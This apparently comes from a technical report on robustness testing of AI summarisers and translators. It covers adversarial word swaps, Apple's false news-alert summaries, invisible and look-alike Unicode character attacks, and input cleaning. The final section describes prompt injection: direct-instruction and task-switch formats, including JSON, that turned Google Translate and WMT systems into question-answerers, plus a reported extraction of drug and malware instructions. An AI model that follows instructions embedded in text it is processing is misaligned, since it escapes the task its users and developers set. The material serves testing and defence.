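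The gain in QuestEval matters more than the gain in ROUGE because QuestEval measures factual consistency. Chen and colleagues report that DASum also did better than the other models on unaltered text, so the repair did not visibly reduce ordinary quality. The altered articles, which are the simpler half of the repair, contributed more than the blurred inputs. Leaving the altered articles out of the training lowered ROUGE-1 on Gigaword by 1.44 points, and leaving out the blurred inputs lowered it by 0.79.

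DASum was trained on the output of the same attack used to test it, and the other models were not. Its advantage might be smaller against a different attack.

In one of the examples, SummAttacker changed "wildfire" to "bonfire" in an article about a threatened ski resort, and DASum's summary still contained "wildfire". This counts as a success because the reference summary has the same word, but the altered article no longer mentioned a wildfire. As with "boiler" and "furnace" in translation, training on altered texts paired with their original references can teach a model to write what such texts usually say, even when the text it is given says something else.

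### Changing only the name

A name swap tests for the same tendency more directly. The tester replaces a person's name in an article, leaves the rest unchanged and checks whether more than the name changes in the summary. In an example from *AdvSumm* (Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues, 2025), BART called a footballer Indian when his name was Ram Gupta and Vietnamese when it was Minh Nguyen.

To measure this, the researchers used Wiki-Nationality, an existing collection of 71,763 test articles with swapped names. The hallucination rate is

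rate = summaries that give a nationality different from the article's / all summaries

Their training method, also called AdvSumm, changes no words. It shifts the vectors that the encoder passes to the decoder:

new vector = old vector + ε × sign(gradient)

The gradient shows which direction increases the error, and ε sets the size of the step. With ε = 0.01, a vector of (0.30, −0.20) and a gradient of (5, −0.1) give (0.31, −0.21). Both numbers move by 0.01 because only the sign of the gradient is used. The model then has to produce the original reference summary from the shifted vectors. This should make it depend less on any small detail of the input, including a name.

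The table shows hallucination rates in per cent for names associated with different regions, and ROUGE-1 scores on ordinary news. Back-translation, the comparison method, adds training articles machine-translated into German and back.

| Model and training | American | Asian | African | European | All | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, standard | 0.84 | 13.41 | 0.92 | 7.55 | 5.61 | 43.45 |
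| BART, back-translation | 1.08 | 8.69 | 1.32 | 4.75 | 3.96 | 41.91 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 0.40 | 4.42 | 0.27 | 1.96 | 1.76 | 40.02 |
| Flan-T5, standard | 0.03 | 2.39 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 39.99 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.02 | 2.33 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 37.86 |

For BART, AdvSumm removed more than two thirds of the wrong nationalities, but the error rate rose slightly for a few pairs of countries, such as Great Britain and Japan. ROUGE-1 fell by 3.4 points, although the paper claims that quality was not compromised.

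Flan-T5, a model tuned to follow instructions, had less than half the error rate of the repaired BART without being repaired itself, and almost the same ROUGE score. Applying AdvSumm to Flan-T5 lowered its ROUGE score by 2.1 points and its error rate by only 0.04 percentage points. Anyone who can choose the model would do better to switch to Flan-T5 than to repair BART.

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues also used AdvSumm to reduce political slant in news summaries, which they measured by adding up scores for emotive words. With Flan-T5, the total fell from 3.26 to 0.84 at the chosen step size. A step ten times larger lowered it to 0.45 but cut ROUGE-1 from 44.8 to 14.5, so the least slanted summaries were close to useless. Summaries at the chosen step size could still be wrong. One article reported a church shooting in which two people died before a security volunteer shot the gunman, and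 the summary added three wounded people the article did not mention.

The method needs separate access to the encoder's output, so it does not apply directly to most current language models, which are decoder-only. The name-swap test works on any summariser.

### Meetings and calls

Companies also use summarisers on meetings and calls, where the text usually comes from a speech recogniser. Results for misspelt news are a poor guide to how summarisers handle these transcripts, because a recogniser's errors are usually real words, while typing errors usually produce words that do not exist.

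Developers measure recognition errors with the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) / words actually spoken

A transcript's word error rate cannot show whether it is good enough to summarise. If a manager says "We can't ship in June" and the speech recogniser outputs "We can ship in June", one word in five is wrong, a rate of 20%, and the meaning is reversed. If the manager says "Um, we, we can't ship in June" and the recogniser drops the hesitation, two words in seven are missing, a rate of 29%, but the meaning is unchanged.

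A better test starts with a recording and a careful human transcript, then compares the summaries of several versions.

| Version of the transcript | What the summary should do |
|---|---|
| Hesitations and repetitions edited out | Serve as the baseline |
| Hesitations, repetitions and broken-off sentences kept | State the same facts as the baseline |
| A speaker corrects a date: "Tuesday, sorry, Thursday" | Give only Thursday |
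| Two speakers' labels exchanged | Assign each promised task to the other person |
| Output of the speech recogniser | State the same decisions, names and deadlines as the baseline |

If the summary is correct when made from the human transcript but wrong when made from the recogniser's output, the tester can look for the misheard word. A list of staff and product names will help the recogniser get some of these words right. For the rest, the product can link each decision in the summary to the matching moment in the recording, so that a participant can check it quickly. If both summaries are wrong, better recognition will not solve the problem.

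### False news alerts on iPhones

Apple's feature summarises "long or stacked notifications" from an app. In 2024, Apple said its on-device language model had about 3 billion parameters and was tuned for tasks including summarising notifications. News alerts are already short, so the system often had to compress several unrelated headlines into one line.

On 21 November 2024, a summary of three New York Times alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. The BBC, which described the case, could not independently verify the screenshot of the summary.

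In December, the BBC complained to Apple about a summary of BBC news alerts. The first part read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", but Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The other two parts, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. T3's *Apple Intelligence news notification summaries have been suspended* gives the original headline as "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court", followed by a mention of his fight against extradition. The word "shooting" in the headline described the crime, but the summary used it for something Mangione did to himself.

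The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes two more errors from a single day in January 2025. One summary wrongly reported that Littler had won the final, when he had won only his semi-final. The other read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and the summary appeared to come from a story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, who is Brazilian and gay.

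Apple first promised only an update that would "further clarify" when a notification was a summary, according to MyJoyOnline's *Apple says it will update AI feature after BBC complaint*. The BBC replied that some summaries completely contradicted its reporting. Later that month, Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps and began showing summaries for other apps in italics. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes Apple promising improvements in a later software update.

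News summaries returned in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that the summaries were optional and appeared in italics with a label naming Apple Intelligence. People who turned them on saw a red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* also describes an option to report problems.

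Apple said it had also improved the summaries, but the visible changes mainly left users to check them for errors. This is a weak safeguard, since people use summaries to avoid reading the original. Heise's *AI summaries reactivated* soon showed odd results from the test version. Apple has since introduced a third generation of its models, so summaries of the old headlines might now contain different errors or none.

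### Identity tests on Apple's model

The suspension did not cover personal messages or email. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports tests of the on-device model that resemble the name swap. The non-profit's researchers wrote 200 news stories, made four versions of each that differed only in the main character's ethnicity, and summarised each version ten times. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the summaries mentioned the ethnicity of 53% of White, 64% of Black, 86% of Hispanic and 89% of Asian characters. The model treated the same detail differently depending on the group, although these summaries were not false.

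A second test did produce false claims. It used more than 70,000 short scenarios in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different professions. An accurate summary would keep the ambiguity, but 77% of the summaries assigned the pronoun to one person, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. About half of all the summaries (0.77 × 0.67 ≈ 0.52) therefore contained an unsupported, stereotyped claim.

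In 900 scenarios about other social characteristics, the model invented a link 15% of the time. One text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and a positive test result without indicating whose it was. The summary attributed the result to the gay client. Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which is about a third of the model's size, invented links in only 6% of the same scenarios, so a small model need not fail this often.

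AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases* points out that the researchers made their texts ambiguous on purpose and used developer tools. The percentages therefore come from a stress test of the model and don't measure the error rate in people's ordinary messages.

### A test with joined headlines

A test set of complete articles would probably have missed Apple's news errors. Apple's system had to combine unrelated alerts, written as headlines that leave out words, into a very short summary. The BBC noted that most users probably see unique summaries because each device combines different alerts. Fifty alerts can form 19,600 groups of three, so no developer could check them all by hand.

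A test can reproduce these conditions in five steps:

1. Collect 300 real news alerts and list the facts in each.
2. Summarise each alert on its own.
3. Join each alert with two unrelated ones, and summarise the group with the alert in first, second and third position.
4. Repeat the third step with alerts on related subjects, such as two stories about tennis players.
5. Rewrite the headlines as complete sentences and run everything again.

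The metamorphic relation is that the facts reported from one alert should not depend on the alerts next to it. If an error occurs when the alert is summarised alone, grouping alerts did not cause it. If the error occurs only in groups, the model is mixing up the stories, and summarising each alert separately should help. If the error disappears when the headline is rewritten as a complete sentence, the headline's clipped style caused it.

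The four errors described above also suggest pairs of headlines that look similar but need different summaries.

| Original news | False summary | Pair to test |
|---|---|---|
| A court issues a warrant for Netanyahu | He has been arrested | "Warrant issued for minister" and "Minister arrested" |
| A shooting suspect has an outburst at court | He shoots himself | "Shooting suspect shouts in court" and "Suspect shot in court" |
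| Littler wins a semi-final | He has won the championship | "Smith wins semi-final" and "Smith wins final" |
| A Brazilian player talks about being gay | Nadal comes out as gay | The same story with and without a famous player's name nearby |

In the first three pairs, the summaries should differ in the same way as the headlines. In the last pair, the summary should not replace the other person with the famous player.

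A small test can easily miss rare errors, as with hallucinated translations. If one summary in 1,000 is false, a million summaries will include about 1,000 false ones, so a feature can pass a small test and still fail publicly within days. Apple has not disclosed how many reports it received.

### Checking facts instead of wording

All these tests need an oracle that flags false claims but not new wording. Fact-level comparison does this by extracting the names, numbers, dates and statements of who did what from each summary and checking them against the source.

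In an invented example, the seed text is: "Harbour Foods will close its Leeds plant on 12 May with the loss of 140 jobs. Union leader Priya Shah urged chief executive Tom Reed to resign." Its summary is: "Harbour Foods to close Leeds plant in May; Shah urges chief executive to resign." After a few typing errors are added to the seed text, the summary becomes: "Harbour Foods to close Leeds plant on 12 May, cutting 140 jobs; union leader Shah resigns."

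| Fact | Source | Summary before | Summary after |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will close | Leeds plant | Correct | Correct |
| Date | 12 May | "May": correct but less exact | Correct |
| Jobs lost | 140 | Not mentioned | Correct |
| Who did what | Shah urged Reed to resign | Correct | Wrong: Shah resigns |

Comparing the two summaries only with each other would show three differences, two of them harmless. Comparing both with the source shows which one is a real error. The share of correct facts falls from three out of three to three out of four, but the tester should also report the error itself, because a false resignation matters more than an imprecise date.

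Checking only names and numbers would not have been enough here, because every name and number in the second summary also occurs in the source, as does the name in "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". The check has to compare complete statements and record whether an event has happened, will happen or is only a demand or an accusation. A simple program can match numbers and dates, but comparing statements takes a person, or an LLM judge whose decisions people spot-check.

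If the perturbation may have changed the meaning, the tester should check the second summary against the altered source. In the wildfire example, "bonfire" would then be correct and DASum's "wildfire" would count as an error.

A product can run the same check before it shows a summary. For news alerts, the phone can display the original headline if the check finds an unsupported statement, since the headline is already short enough to read.

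## Invisible and look-alike characters

Two texts that look the same on a screen can reach a translation system as different tokens, because computers store characters as numbers, not shapes. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) used such differences to damage the output of translation systems from Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Cleaning the text first can prevent most of this damage, but simple cleaning rules also harm legitimate text in Persian, Sinhala and other languages.

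### How identical text becomes different input

Unicode, the standard for storing text in nearly all languages, gives every character a number called a code point. The word "pay" has the code points 112, 97 and 121. If someone replaces the "a" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape, the 97 becomes 1072. Most fonts draw the two letters alike, but a tokeniser processes only the numbers. It may have one token for the Latin word and break the mixed one into pieces, much as it does with a misspelt word.

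In 2021, Google Translate correctly translated "paypal" into Russian as "PayPal". When Boucher and colleagues typed the word with a Cyrillic "a", the system returned the Russian word for "father".

They tested four ways of changing the stored text without visibly changing what a reader sees.

| Change | Stored text | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | "fat", a zero-width space, "her" | father |
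| Look-alike | "pay" with a Cyrillic "a" | pay |
| Reordering | A mark that reverses the direction, then "4321" | 1234 |
| Deletion | "fox", a backspace, "ol" | fool |

Reordering characters can do the most harm with the least warning. It uses Unicode's direction marks, which exist because people mix scripts, as when an Arabic newspaper quotes an English phrase. One test sentence appeared on the screen as "Send money to account 1234", but the French translation named account 4321. Deletions are harder to use in an attack because the deleted letters are usually lost when someone copies the text.

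### The translation experiment

Boucher and colleagues attacked an English–French model from Facebook's Fairseq collection. They used 500 sentences and allowed up to five changes in each. The attack was black-box and relied on differential evolution, a search method that starts with 32 random ways of altering the sentence. Each candidate is a list of numbers that specifies which characters to change and where. The program makes new candidates by combining the numbers of three old ones:

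new number = a + F × (b − c)

F sets the step size. If three candidates put a character at positions 4, 20 and 12, and F is 0.5, the new position is 4 + 0.5 × (20 − 12) = 8. The program translates the new version and keeps it if it changes the translation at least as much as the candidate it would replace. Ten rounds need about 350 translations, and the search took about seven minutes per sentence.

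The paper shows the average BLEU scores only in a graph, but it gives exact scores for one sentence, "And I think about my father."

| Invisible characters | BLEU | Meaning of the French output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father |
| 1 | 19.3 | And I think it's the end of the line for my father |
| 2 | 12.4 | And I think that worry about my body fat worries him or her |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's "soul" must not be confused with another's |
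| 4 | 1.9 | Mostly the word "parent", repeated |
| 5 | 0.9 | Mostly the word "and", repeated |

The mention of body fat comes from a zero-width space that split "father" into "fat" and "her". With three or more of these characters in the input, the model produced text unrelated to the source or repeated the same phrases, like the hallucinating translation systems described earlier.

Unlike word replacements, invisible and look-alike characters clearly preserve the sentence's meaning, because the reader sees the same sentence. Any real error in the new translation is therefore a fault. A tester who applies Michel and colleagues' success criterion should set the source similarity to 1 rather than calculate it with chrF, which compares code points and would give a lower value.

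The same search can look for text that is slow to translate. Boucher and colleagues report that such text at least doubled processing time, and that reordering increased it the most. Sending many such inputs at once might overload a service.

### How the companies responded

Boucher and colleagues also attacked Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure translator, but cost limited them to 20 short sentences and three rounds of search. Sentences made to defeat one service also damaged the other's output, so an attacker could run the search on one system and use the results on another.

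The researchers told the companies what they had found, but almost nothing had changed more than two years later, according to *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024). The exception was Google Translate, which by then seemed to handle look-alikes and invisible characters correctly, although direction marks still caused errors.

Boucher suggests that security teams and language-technology teams each expected the other to fix the problem, and that retraining a large model is expensive. But cleaning the input needs no retraining. A service can also warn its users. Since a related attack on program code, the code-sharing site GitHub has displayed a banner above files that contain direction marks.

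### One letter in a summary

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, give an example of a summary that lost its main point after one letter was changed in the source article. The article began by reporting a breakthrough in solar power at Stanford University. Its second sentence said a new silicon nanowire design converted 40% more energy than traditional panels. The original summary contained both facts. When Thota and Nilizadeh replaced the "n" in "silicon" with a Cyrillic look-alike, the new summary mentioned only the testing and the lead researcher's hopes for wider use.

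This single example doesn't show how often the problem occurs. The paper doesn't name the model behind it or show repeated summaries of the unaltered article, so part of the difference may be chance. The same researchers' 2024 tests of lead bias are better evidence. As described earlier, single look-alike letters did far more damage to BART than to the chatbots.

The 2026 paper uses look-alikes and other changes to the opening to detect summarisers that someone has deliberately trained on manipulated summaries. The measure is

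sensitivity = (omission rate after the change − omission rate before) / omission rate before

If a model omits the opening from 20% of summaries before the change and 50% after it, its sensitivity is 1.5. Thota and Nilizadeh report that manipulated models were two to three times as sensitive as clean ones. The comparison needs clean models of a similar kind, because in the 2024 tests single look-alike letters raised BART's omission rate from 13% to 86%, a sensitivity of 5.6, although nobody had manipulated its training data.

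### Stray characters in ordinary text

Unusual characters also reach translation systems without an attacker. Many PDFs store the "fi" in "file" as a single joined character, which stays joined when the text is copied. Web pages use zero-width spaces and soft hyphens to mark where a long word may break. On a Russian keyboard, the Cyrillic letter that looks like "c" is on the same key as the Latin one, so someone who forgets to switch layouts can put it into an English word without noticing. Some people choose unusual characters for decoration. *Data interference* (2025), a study of faults in text collections, includes examples of the word "love" written with look-alike characters.

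Characters that appear by accident probably do less damage than ones placed by a search algorithm. Boucher inserted characters at random positions in 100 questions and sent the questions to Google and Bing. As the number of characters rose from one to nine, the results generally differed more from those for the original question. Direction marks did more harm, and three of them replaced about 90% of Google's results.

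### Do current models still fail?

Most large language models can represent any character, so unknown tokens are no longer the main problem. Boucher points out that an invisible character still turns a familiar word into an unfamiliar series of tokens, and that text reordered with direction marks still reaches the model in the wrong order.

In 2023, he gave altered article titles to Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard, and used chrF to compare the answers with those for the unaltered titles. Direction marks lowered the similarity by 92% for Bing and 94% for Bard, and look-alikes lowered it by 85% and 88%. Zero-width characters lowered it less, by 30–36% and 52–61%. Chatbots rephrase their answers anyway, so the smaller drops may partly reflect harmless rewording, but the larger ones probably do not.

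*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) uses look-alike characters to stop students from having LLMs solve their exercises. Popular LLMs read many of these characters as the originals but failed to recognise others, including a version of the digit 7 that people can read easily. The study searched for characters that would fool the models, so it doesn't give a failure rate, and it didn't test translation or summarisation. The finding about the digit 7 is still a good reason to include digits in a test.

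### Cleaning the text

A cleaning program can remove these differences before the text reaches the tokeniser, but each step misses something and can damage legitimate text.

| Step | What it repairs | What it misses | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply direction marks and backspaces | Reordered text and deletions | Look-alikes, zero-width characters | Arabic and Hebrew, if it also reverses ordinary words |
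| Unicode normalisation (compatibility form) | Joined "fi", decorative letters | Cyrillic look-alikes, zero-width characters | "10²" becomes "102" |
| Delete invisible characters | Zero-width spaces, soft hyphens | Look-alikes, reordered text | Persian, Sinhala, Khmer, some emoji |
| Map look-alikes to one alphabet | Cyrillic "a" in an English word | "l" and "I", which share an alphabet | Russian "сор" ("litter") becomes "cop" |

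The program should apply direction marks and backspaces before deleting them. If it deletes the direction mark from the bank example without applying it first, the remaining text is "account 4321", and the attack succeeds. Likewise, deleting a backspace without applying it leaves the letter it should have removed.

**Normalisation.** Unicode defines two types of equivalence between characters, which *Data interference* calls canonical and compatibility equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" as one code point or as "e" followed by an accent. Using one form throughout the text is nearly always safe. Compatibility equivalence also covers characters with different uses, such as "2" and "²". Normalising such characters turns "2½ cups" into "21⁄2 cups". A cleaner should therefore apply the canonical form everywhere and replace only a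 short list of compatibility characters, such as joined letters.

Deleting everything that Unicode classes as a control or format character gets rid of invisible characters, but it also deletes tabs, line breaks and some visible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested all 235 of these code points in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and kept only 130 as invisible. The others included an Arabic number sign.

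Some invisible characters are part of correct spelling. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that the zero-width non-joiner keeps two characters from joining. Persian uses it after the prefix in verbs such as "mi-khāham" ("I want"). Sinhala uses the zero-width joiner, which has the opposite effect, in the name of Sri Lanka. Khmer has no spaces between words, so writers often mark the boundaries with zero-width spaces. Cleaning that deletes these characters gives the model spellings that may be rarer in its training data, and rare spellings are the problem cleaning should solve.

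A better rule deletes joiners and non-joiners between Latin letters but keeps them in scripts that need them. This leaves a gap for attackers, because some Persian letters never join the next one and a non-joiner after them changes nothing visible. The program can delete it there too. (Deleting invisible characters also removes some instructions that an attacker has hidden from the reader.)

**Look-alikes.** Unicode publishes one list of characters that fonts should draw identically and another of characters that people easily confuse. The second list is meant for comparing texts, not rewriting them. It maps the digit 1 to a lowercase "l" and 0 to a capital "O", so applying it to a whole document would corrupt any numbers containing those digits.

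Boucher proposes changing only words that mix alphabets, replacing the odd letters with look-alikes from the word's main alphabet, since writers often mix languages in a sentence but rarely in a word. This leaves Russian text alone, but misses an English "cop" written entirely in Cyrillic letters. It can also change the physics formula "hν", which contains a Greek letter, into "hv". Boucher warns against discarding suspicious words, because attackers could then choose which words the system drops.

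These steps work best together. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) studies watermarks made of look-alike and invisible characters in 40 languages. Mapping look-alike characters alone left the invisible ones in place, but combining transformations erased the watermarks in every language.

**Reading the text as an image.** Boucher and colleagues also rendered each sentence as an image and converted it back to text with optical character recognition (OCR). This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most that used look-alikes, but it lowered the BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2% because the OCR program misread some of it. They had tuned the program to the one font used in the images and reused attacks made against the translator alone. A new search for attacks against the combined system might find more failures.

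### Testing the cleaning step

Testing a cleaning program is easier than testing a translator because the tester doesn't need any translations. The tester alters a seed text, cleans both the original and the altered version, and compares the results character by character. If they match, the model receives the same input both times, so the alteration can't have caused any remaining difference in the output. The TextAttack software library includes the four attacks as a ready-made recipe, and Boucher and colleagues offer a browser tool that detects invisible and look-alike characters in a text.

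A second set of texts, used to check whether cleaning causes damage, should contain correctly written Persian, Sinhala, Khmer and Russian, along with fractions, formulas and emoji. The tester compares each cleaned text with the original, and any difference that a reader of the language would notice is a fault in the cleaner. The tester should also check invisible changes to the spelling, for example by translating both versions, because the model may have learnt only one of the spellings.

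## Instructions inside the text: Google Translate answering questions

A translator built on a large language model sometimes follows an instruction in the source text instead of translating it. In February 2026, users found that they could make Google Translate's new Advanced mode answer questions, while the older Classic mode only translated them. Researchers already knew of this weakness. In a 2024 test with text that asked for an answer instead of a translation, an automatic judge found answers in 46% of the outputs of general-purpose language models and 14% of those of commercial online translators.

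Text written to cause such a task switch is called a prompt injection. A switch can also happen by accident, because manuals, exam papers and emails often contain questions and instructions.

### What users found

Google announced the change of model on 12 December 2025. Yao (2025) writes in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* that Gemini, Google's family of language models, would improve translation of idioms and slang. The rollout began in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 other languages. According to Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations*, some iPhone users had earlier received a menu with a fast mode and an Advanced mode, and the Advanced mode used Gemini but covered only English with French and Spanish.

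A Tumblr user then posted screenshots of Google Translate answering questions. Phonandroid's *Google Traduction se met curieusement à discuter avec les utilisateurs* describes a similar post on X from 6 February 2026. In a typical example, the input was a question in Chinese followed by a line in English asking for an answer. Google Translate translated the question correctly but replaced the English line with an answer. It should have repeated that line, which was already in the target language.

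Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported on 9 February that only Advanced mode answered questions instead of translating them, and that switching to Classic mode avoided this.

The most detailed account is *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Its author repeated the Tumblr user's tests on 7 February, using a desktop browser and a connection through Chicago. All but one worked, though a question about whether the system was conscious got an answer only about half the time. The attack worked from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English, but not from English into other languages. When the added line was in French, German or Japanese, the service translated it instead of following it.

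Other people got mixed results. Some commenters on the post could not reproduce the behaviour by 10 February. One had to set the source language to automatic detection to get it to work. Another got an answer in a desktop browser but not when the browser identified itself as a phone. Google may have been serving different translators to different devices and regions, which would explain much of the variation.

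Google had not commented when Android Authority published its report, and Android Central's *Google Translate's latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* found no public response either. Google does not appear to have made a statement or announced a fix since. The failed attempts are poor evidence of an unannounced fix, because they began within three days of the successful ones, while other users were still getting answers.

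The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that one user got the service to write instructions for making drugs and malware, though Android Central saw no real harm in the fault. In all these cases, the person who entered the text also wrote the injection. The LessWrong author did not test translating documents or web pages, where a stranger could write the injection and the reader might never notice it.

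### What the answers do not prove

The LessWrong author drew three conclusions from the tests. The first, that Google Translate now uses a language model, is right, and Google had said so in December. Nobody outside Google knows which model it is. When asked, the service has answered that it is Gemini 1.5 Pro, but The Decoder rightly calls that answer unreliable, since language models often identify themselves incorrectly.

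The second conclusion is that training a model for translation does not make it reliably separate text to translate from instructions to follow. The outputs fit this explanation, but the author did not know how Google had trained the model, or even whether Google had tuned it for translation. A general model with a weak prompt could produce the same outputs.

The third is that the model outputs claims of being conscious unless its developers train it not to. The commenters gave good reasons to doubt this. The service's answers also included statements that it was happy, that it was sad, that it was wearing trousers and that it worked as a teacher. When asked about its hair, it returned a template with a blank for the colour. One commenter suggested that the model was generating examples of possible answers, which explains all the outputs better than the author's reading does.

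A commenter's result also casts doubt on one of the replicated findings. The author reported that rewording the added line stopped the attack from working, but the commenter used a different request and got the service to rewrite a sentence at a chosen length. Blocking only the published wording would therefore leave the fault in place.

### How source text becomes an instruction

An LLM receives its instruction and the source text in a single sequence. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of token in this sequence. Structural tokens mark where each part begins and ends, instruction tokens come from the developer, and data tokens come from the user or a document.

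Suppose a school uses a translator whose prompt template says "Translate the following text into English", and a teacher enters a Spanish exam paper that says "Answer three questions from Section B". The model receives two instructions in a row, and either can influence each output token. General-purpose models have also learnt from many examples to follow a question with an answer.

A dedicated translation model trained only on pairs of sentences has not learnt to answer questions in the text, because its training data always paired a question with its translation. It can still mistranslate a question.

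The product can't solve the problem by rejecting any text that contains instructions. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), for example, used GPT-4o-mini to translate prompts for other language models into Persian and Chinese. Such prompts consist almost entirely of instructions. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to translate requests for code or images rather than carry them out, which is the right behaviour for any translator.

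### The first tests with TruthfulQA

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) tested the problem systematically in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection Attacks*. They took the 817 English questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models give truthful answers, and translated them into German, French, Romanian and Russian with a dedicated model. For the attack, they began each input with a short instruction to answer the question instead of translating it. They ran six families of models, including GPT-3, Llama 2 and Llama 2's chat version.

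BLEU was unsuitable as an oracle. For the reference "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?", a good translation that used "films" and "offensiveness" scored 23. The answer "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive" scored 39 because it repeats more of the reference's words.

Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted the outputs that ended with a question mark. From German to English, the average share fell from 90% on the plain questions to 63% under attack. From English to German, it fell from 73% to 49%.

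The systems also did worse on plain questions when translating from English than into it, which suggests that a question interferes more with translation when it is in the language a model handles best. Part of the gap for German arises because two of the model families were tested only from English. But the gap is similar for Russian, where the same families were tested in both directions, with 90% into English and 71% from English.

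Larger models were not always safer. When GPT-3 models translated from English into German or French under attack, the share of outputs that were questions was highest for the medium sizes and much lower for the largest. Two later models of that largest size, from the GPT-3.5 series, reversed the trend. For Llama 2, including one example translation in the prompt prevented the decline. These models are now old, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that a bigger model will fix the fault.

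The question-mark check also misses some failures. Without an example in the prompt, Llama 2 often copied the English question instead of translating it. The copy ended with a question mark and passed, although its BLEU score was below 10.

### Five attacks on the WMT 2024 systems

Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, extended the method to all the systems and language pairs of that year's WMT translation competition. The suite has one clean condition, the TruthfulQA questions alone, and five attack formats:

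- **Direct instruction:** a request to answer the question, placed in front of it.
- **Task switch without an example:** text that imitates a finished translation, followed by a new request to answer a question. If the product's own instruction is read as applying only to the first part, the model may treat the rest as a new task.
- **Task switch with an example:** the same, with a sample question and answer added.
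- **The two task switches in JSON:** the same content in a format that programs use to exchange data. If the product stores the user's text in JSON as well, the model may confuse the two.

The correct output always translates everything, including the request. GPT-4o-mini labelled each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table gives the percentage it labelled as answers.

| Condition | General-purpose LLMs | LLMs tuned for translation | Other competition entries | Online services | All |
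|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Direct instruction | 46 | 26 | 22 | 14 | 27 |
| Task switch | 39 | 31 | 30 | 32 | 33 |
| Task switch with an example | 36 | 27 | 23 | 28 | 28 |
| Task switch in JSON | 13 | 10 | 13 | 6 | 11 |
| Task switch in JSON with an example | 22 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 13 |

Miceli-Barone and Sun call the online services strikingly robust. The services did resist the direct instruction and the JSON format, but under the plain task switch they answered questions about as often as the tuned models did. Testing only one attack format would have missed this difference.

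They also write that the JSON attacks tended to confuse the systems into irrelevant output. The judge's labels do not support this. The judge put 27% of the outputs in neither category under the JSON task switch and 26% under the plain one. More of the outputs were translations under the JSON switch, 62% compared with 41%.

The effect of the attack's language varied by system. In two language pairs without English, Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese, the researchers tried each attack in English and in the source language. When the direct instruction was in English rather than the source language, the online services answered 17 percentage points more often, but the general-purpose models answered 23 points less often. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also reports mixed results for a different attack, which tried to extract a passport number from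 Gemini 2.0. Translating the English injections into four other languages made 74% of them less successful, but some weak ones became stronger, especially in Chinese. A tester should therefore write the added instruction in the source language, the target language and English.

### A composite score that barely moved

The suite also has a composite attack score, which averages several measures that are supposed to rise when an attack succeeds. The score hardly changed in response to the direct instruction.

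| Systems | Composite: clean | Composite: direct | Judged answers: clean | Judged answers: direct | Ends with a question mark: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose LLMs | 0.26 | 0.41 | 6% | 46% | 62% |
| LLMs tuned for translation | 0.26 | 0.28 | 6% | 26% | 95% |
| Other competition entries | 0.29 | 0.29 | 6% | 22% | 72% |
| Online services | 0.26 | 0.20 | 7% | 14% | 94% |
| All | 0.27 | 0.29 | 6% | 27% | 81% |

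Across all systems, the share of answers rose from 6% to 27%, while the composite rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. For the online services, answers doubled but the composite fell, so the attack would seem to have made them safer to anyone who looked only at the composite.

An average can hide a change in one of its parts. Suppose a composite score is the average of four measures. On clean text, the share of answers is 0.06 and the other three measures are 0.34 each, so the average is 0.27. Under attack, the share of answers rises to 0.27 and the others drop to 0.30, so the average is 0.29. The values for the individual measures are invented, but they reproduce the published averages.

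A score of 0.27 with no attack is a reason for caution, because some of the measures probably react to wording that questions and answers share. The suite also checks whether an output's BLEU score is higher against the reference translation than against a list of possible answers. Only 66% of the clean outputs passed this check, although the judge classified 85% of them as translations.

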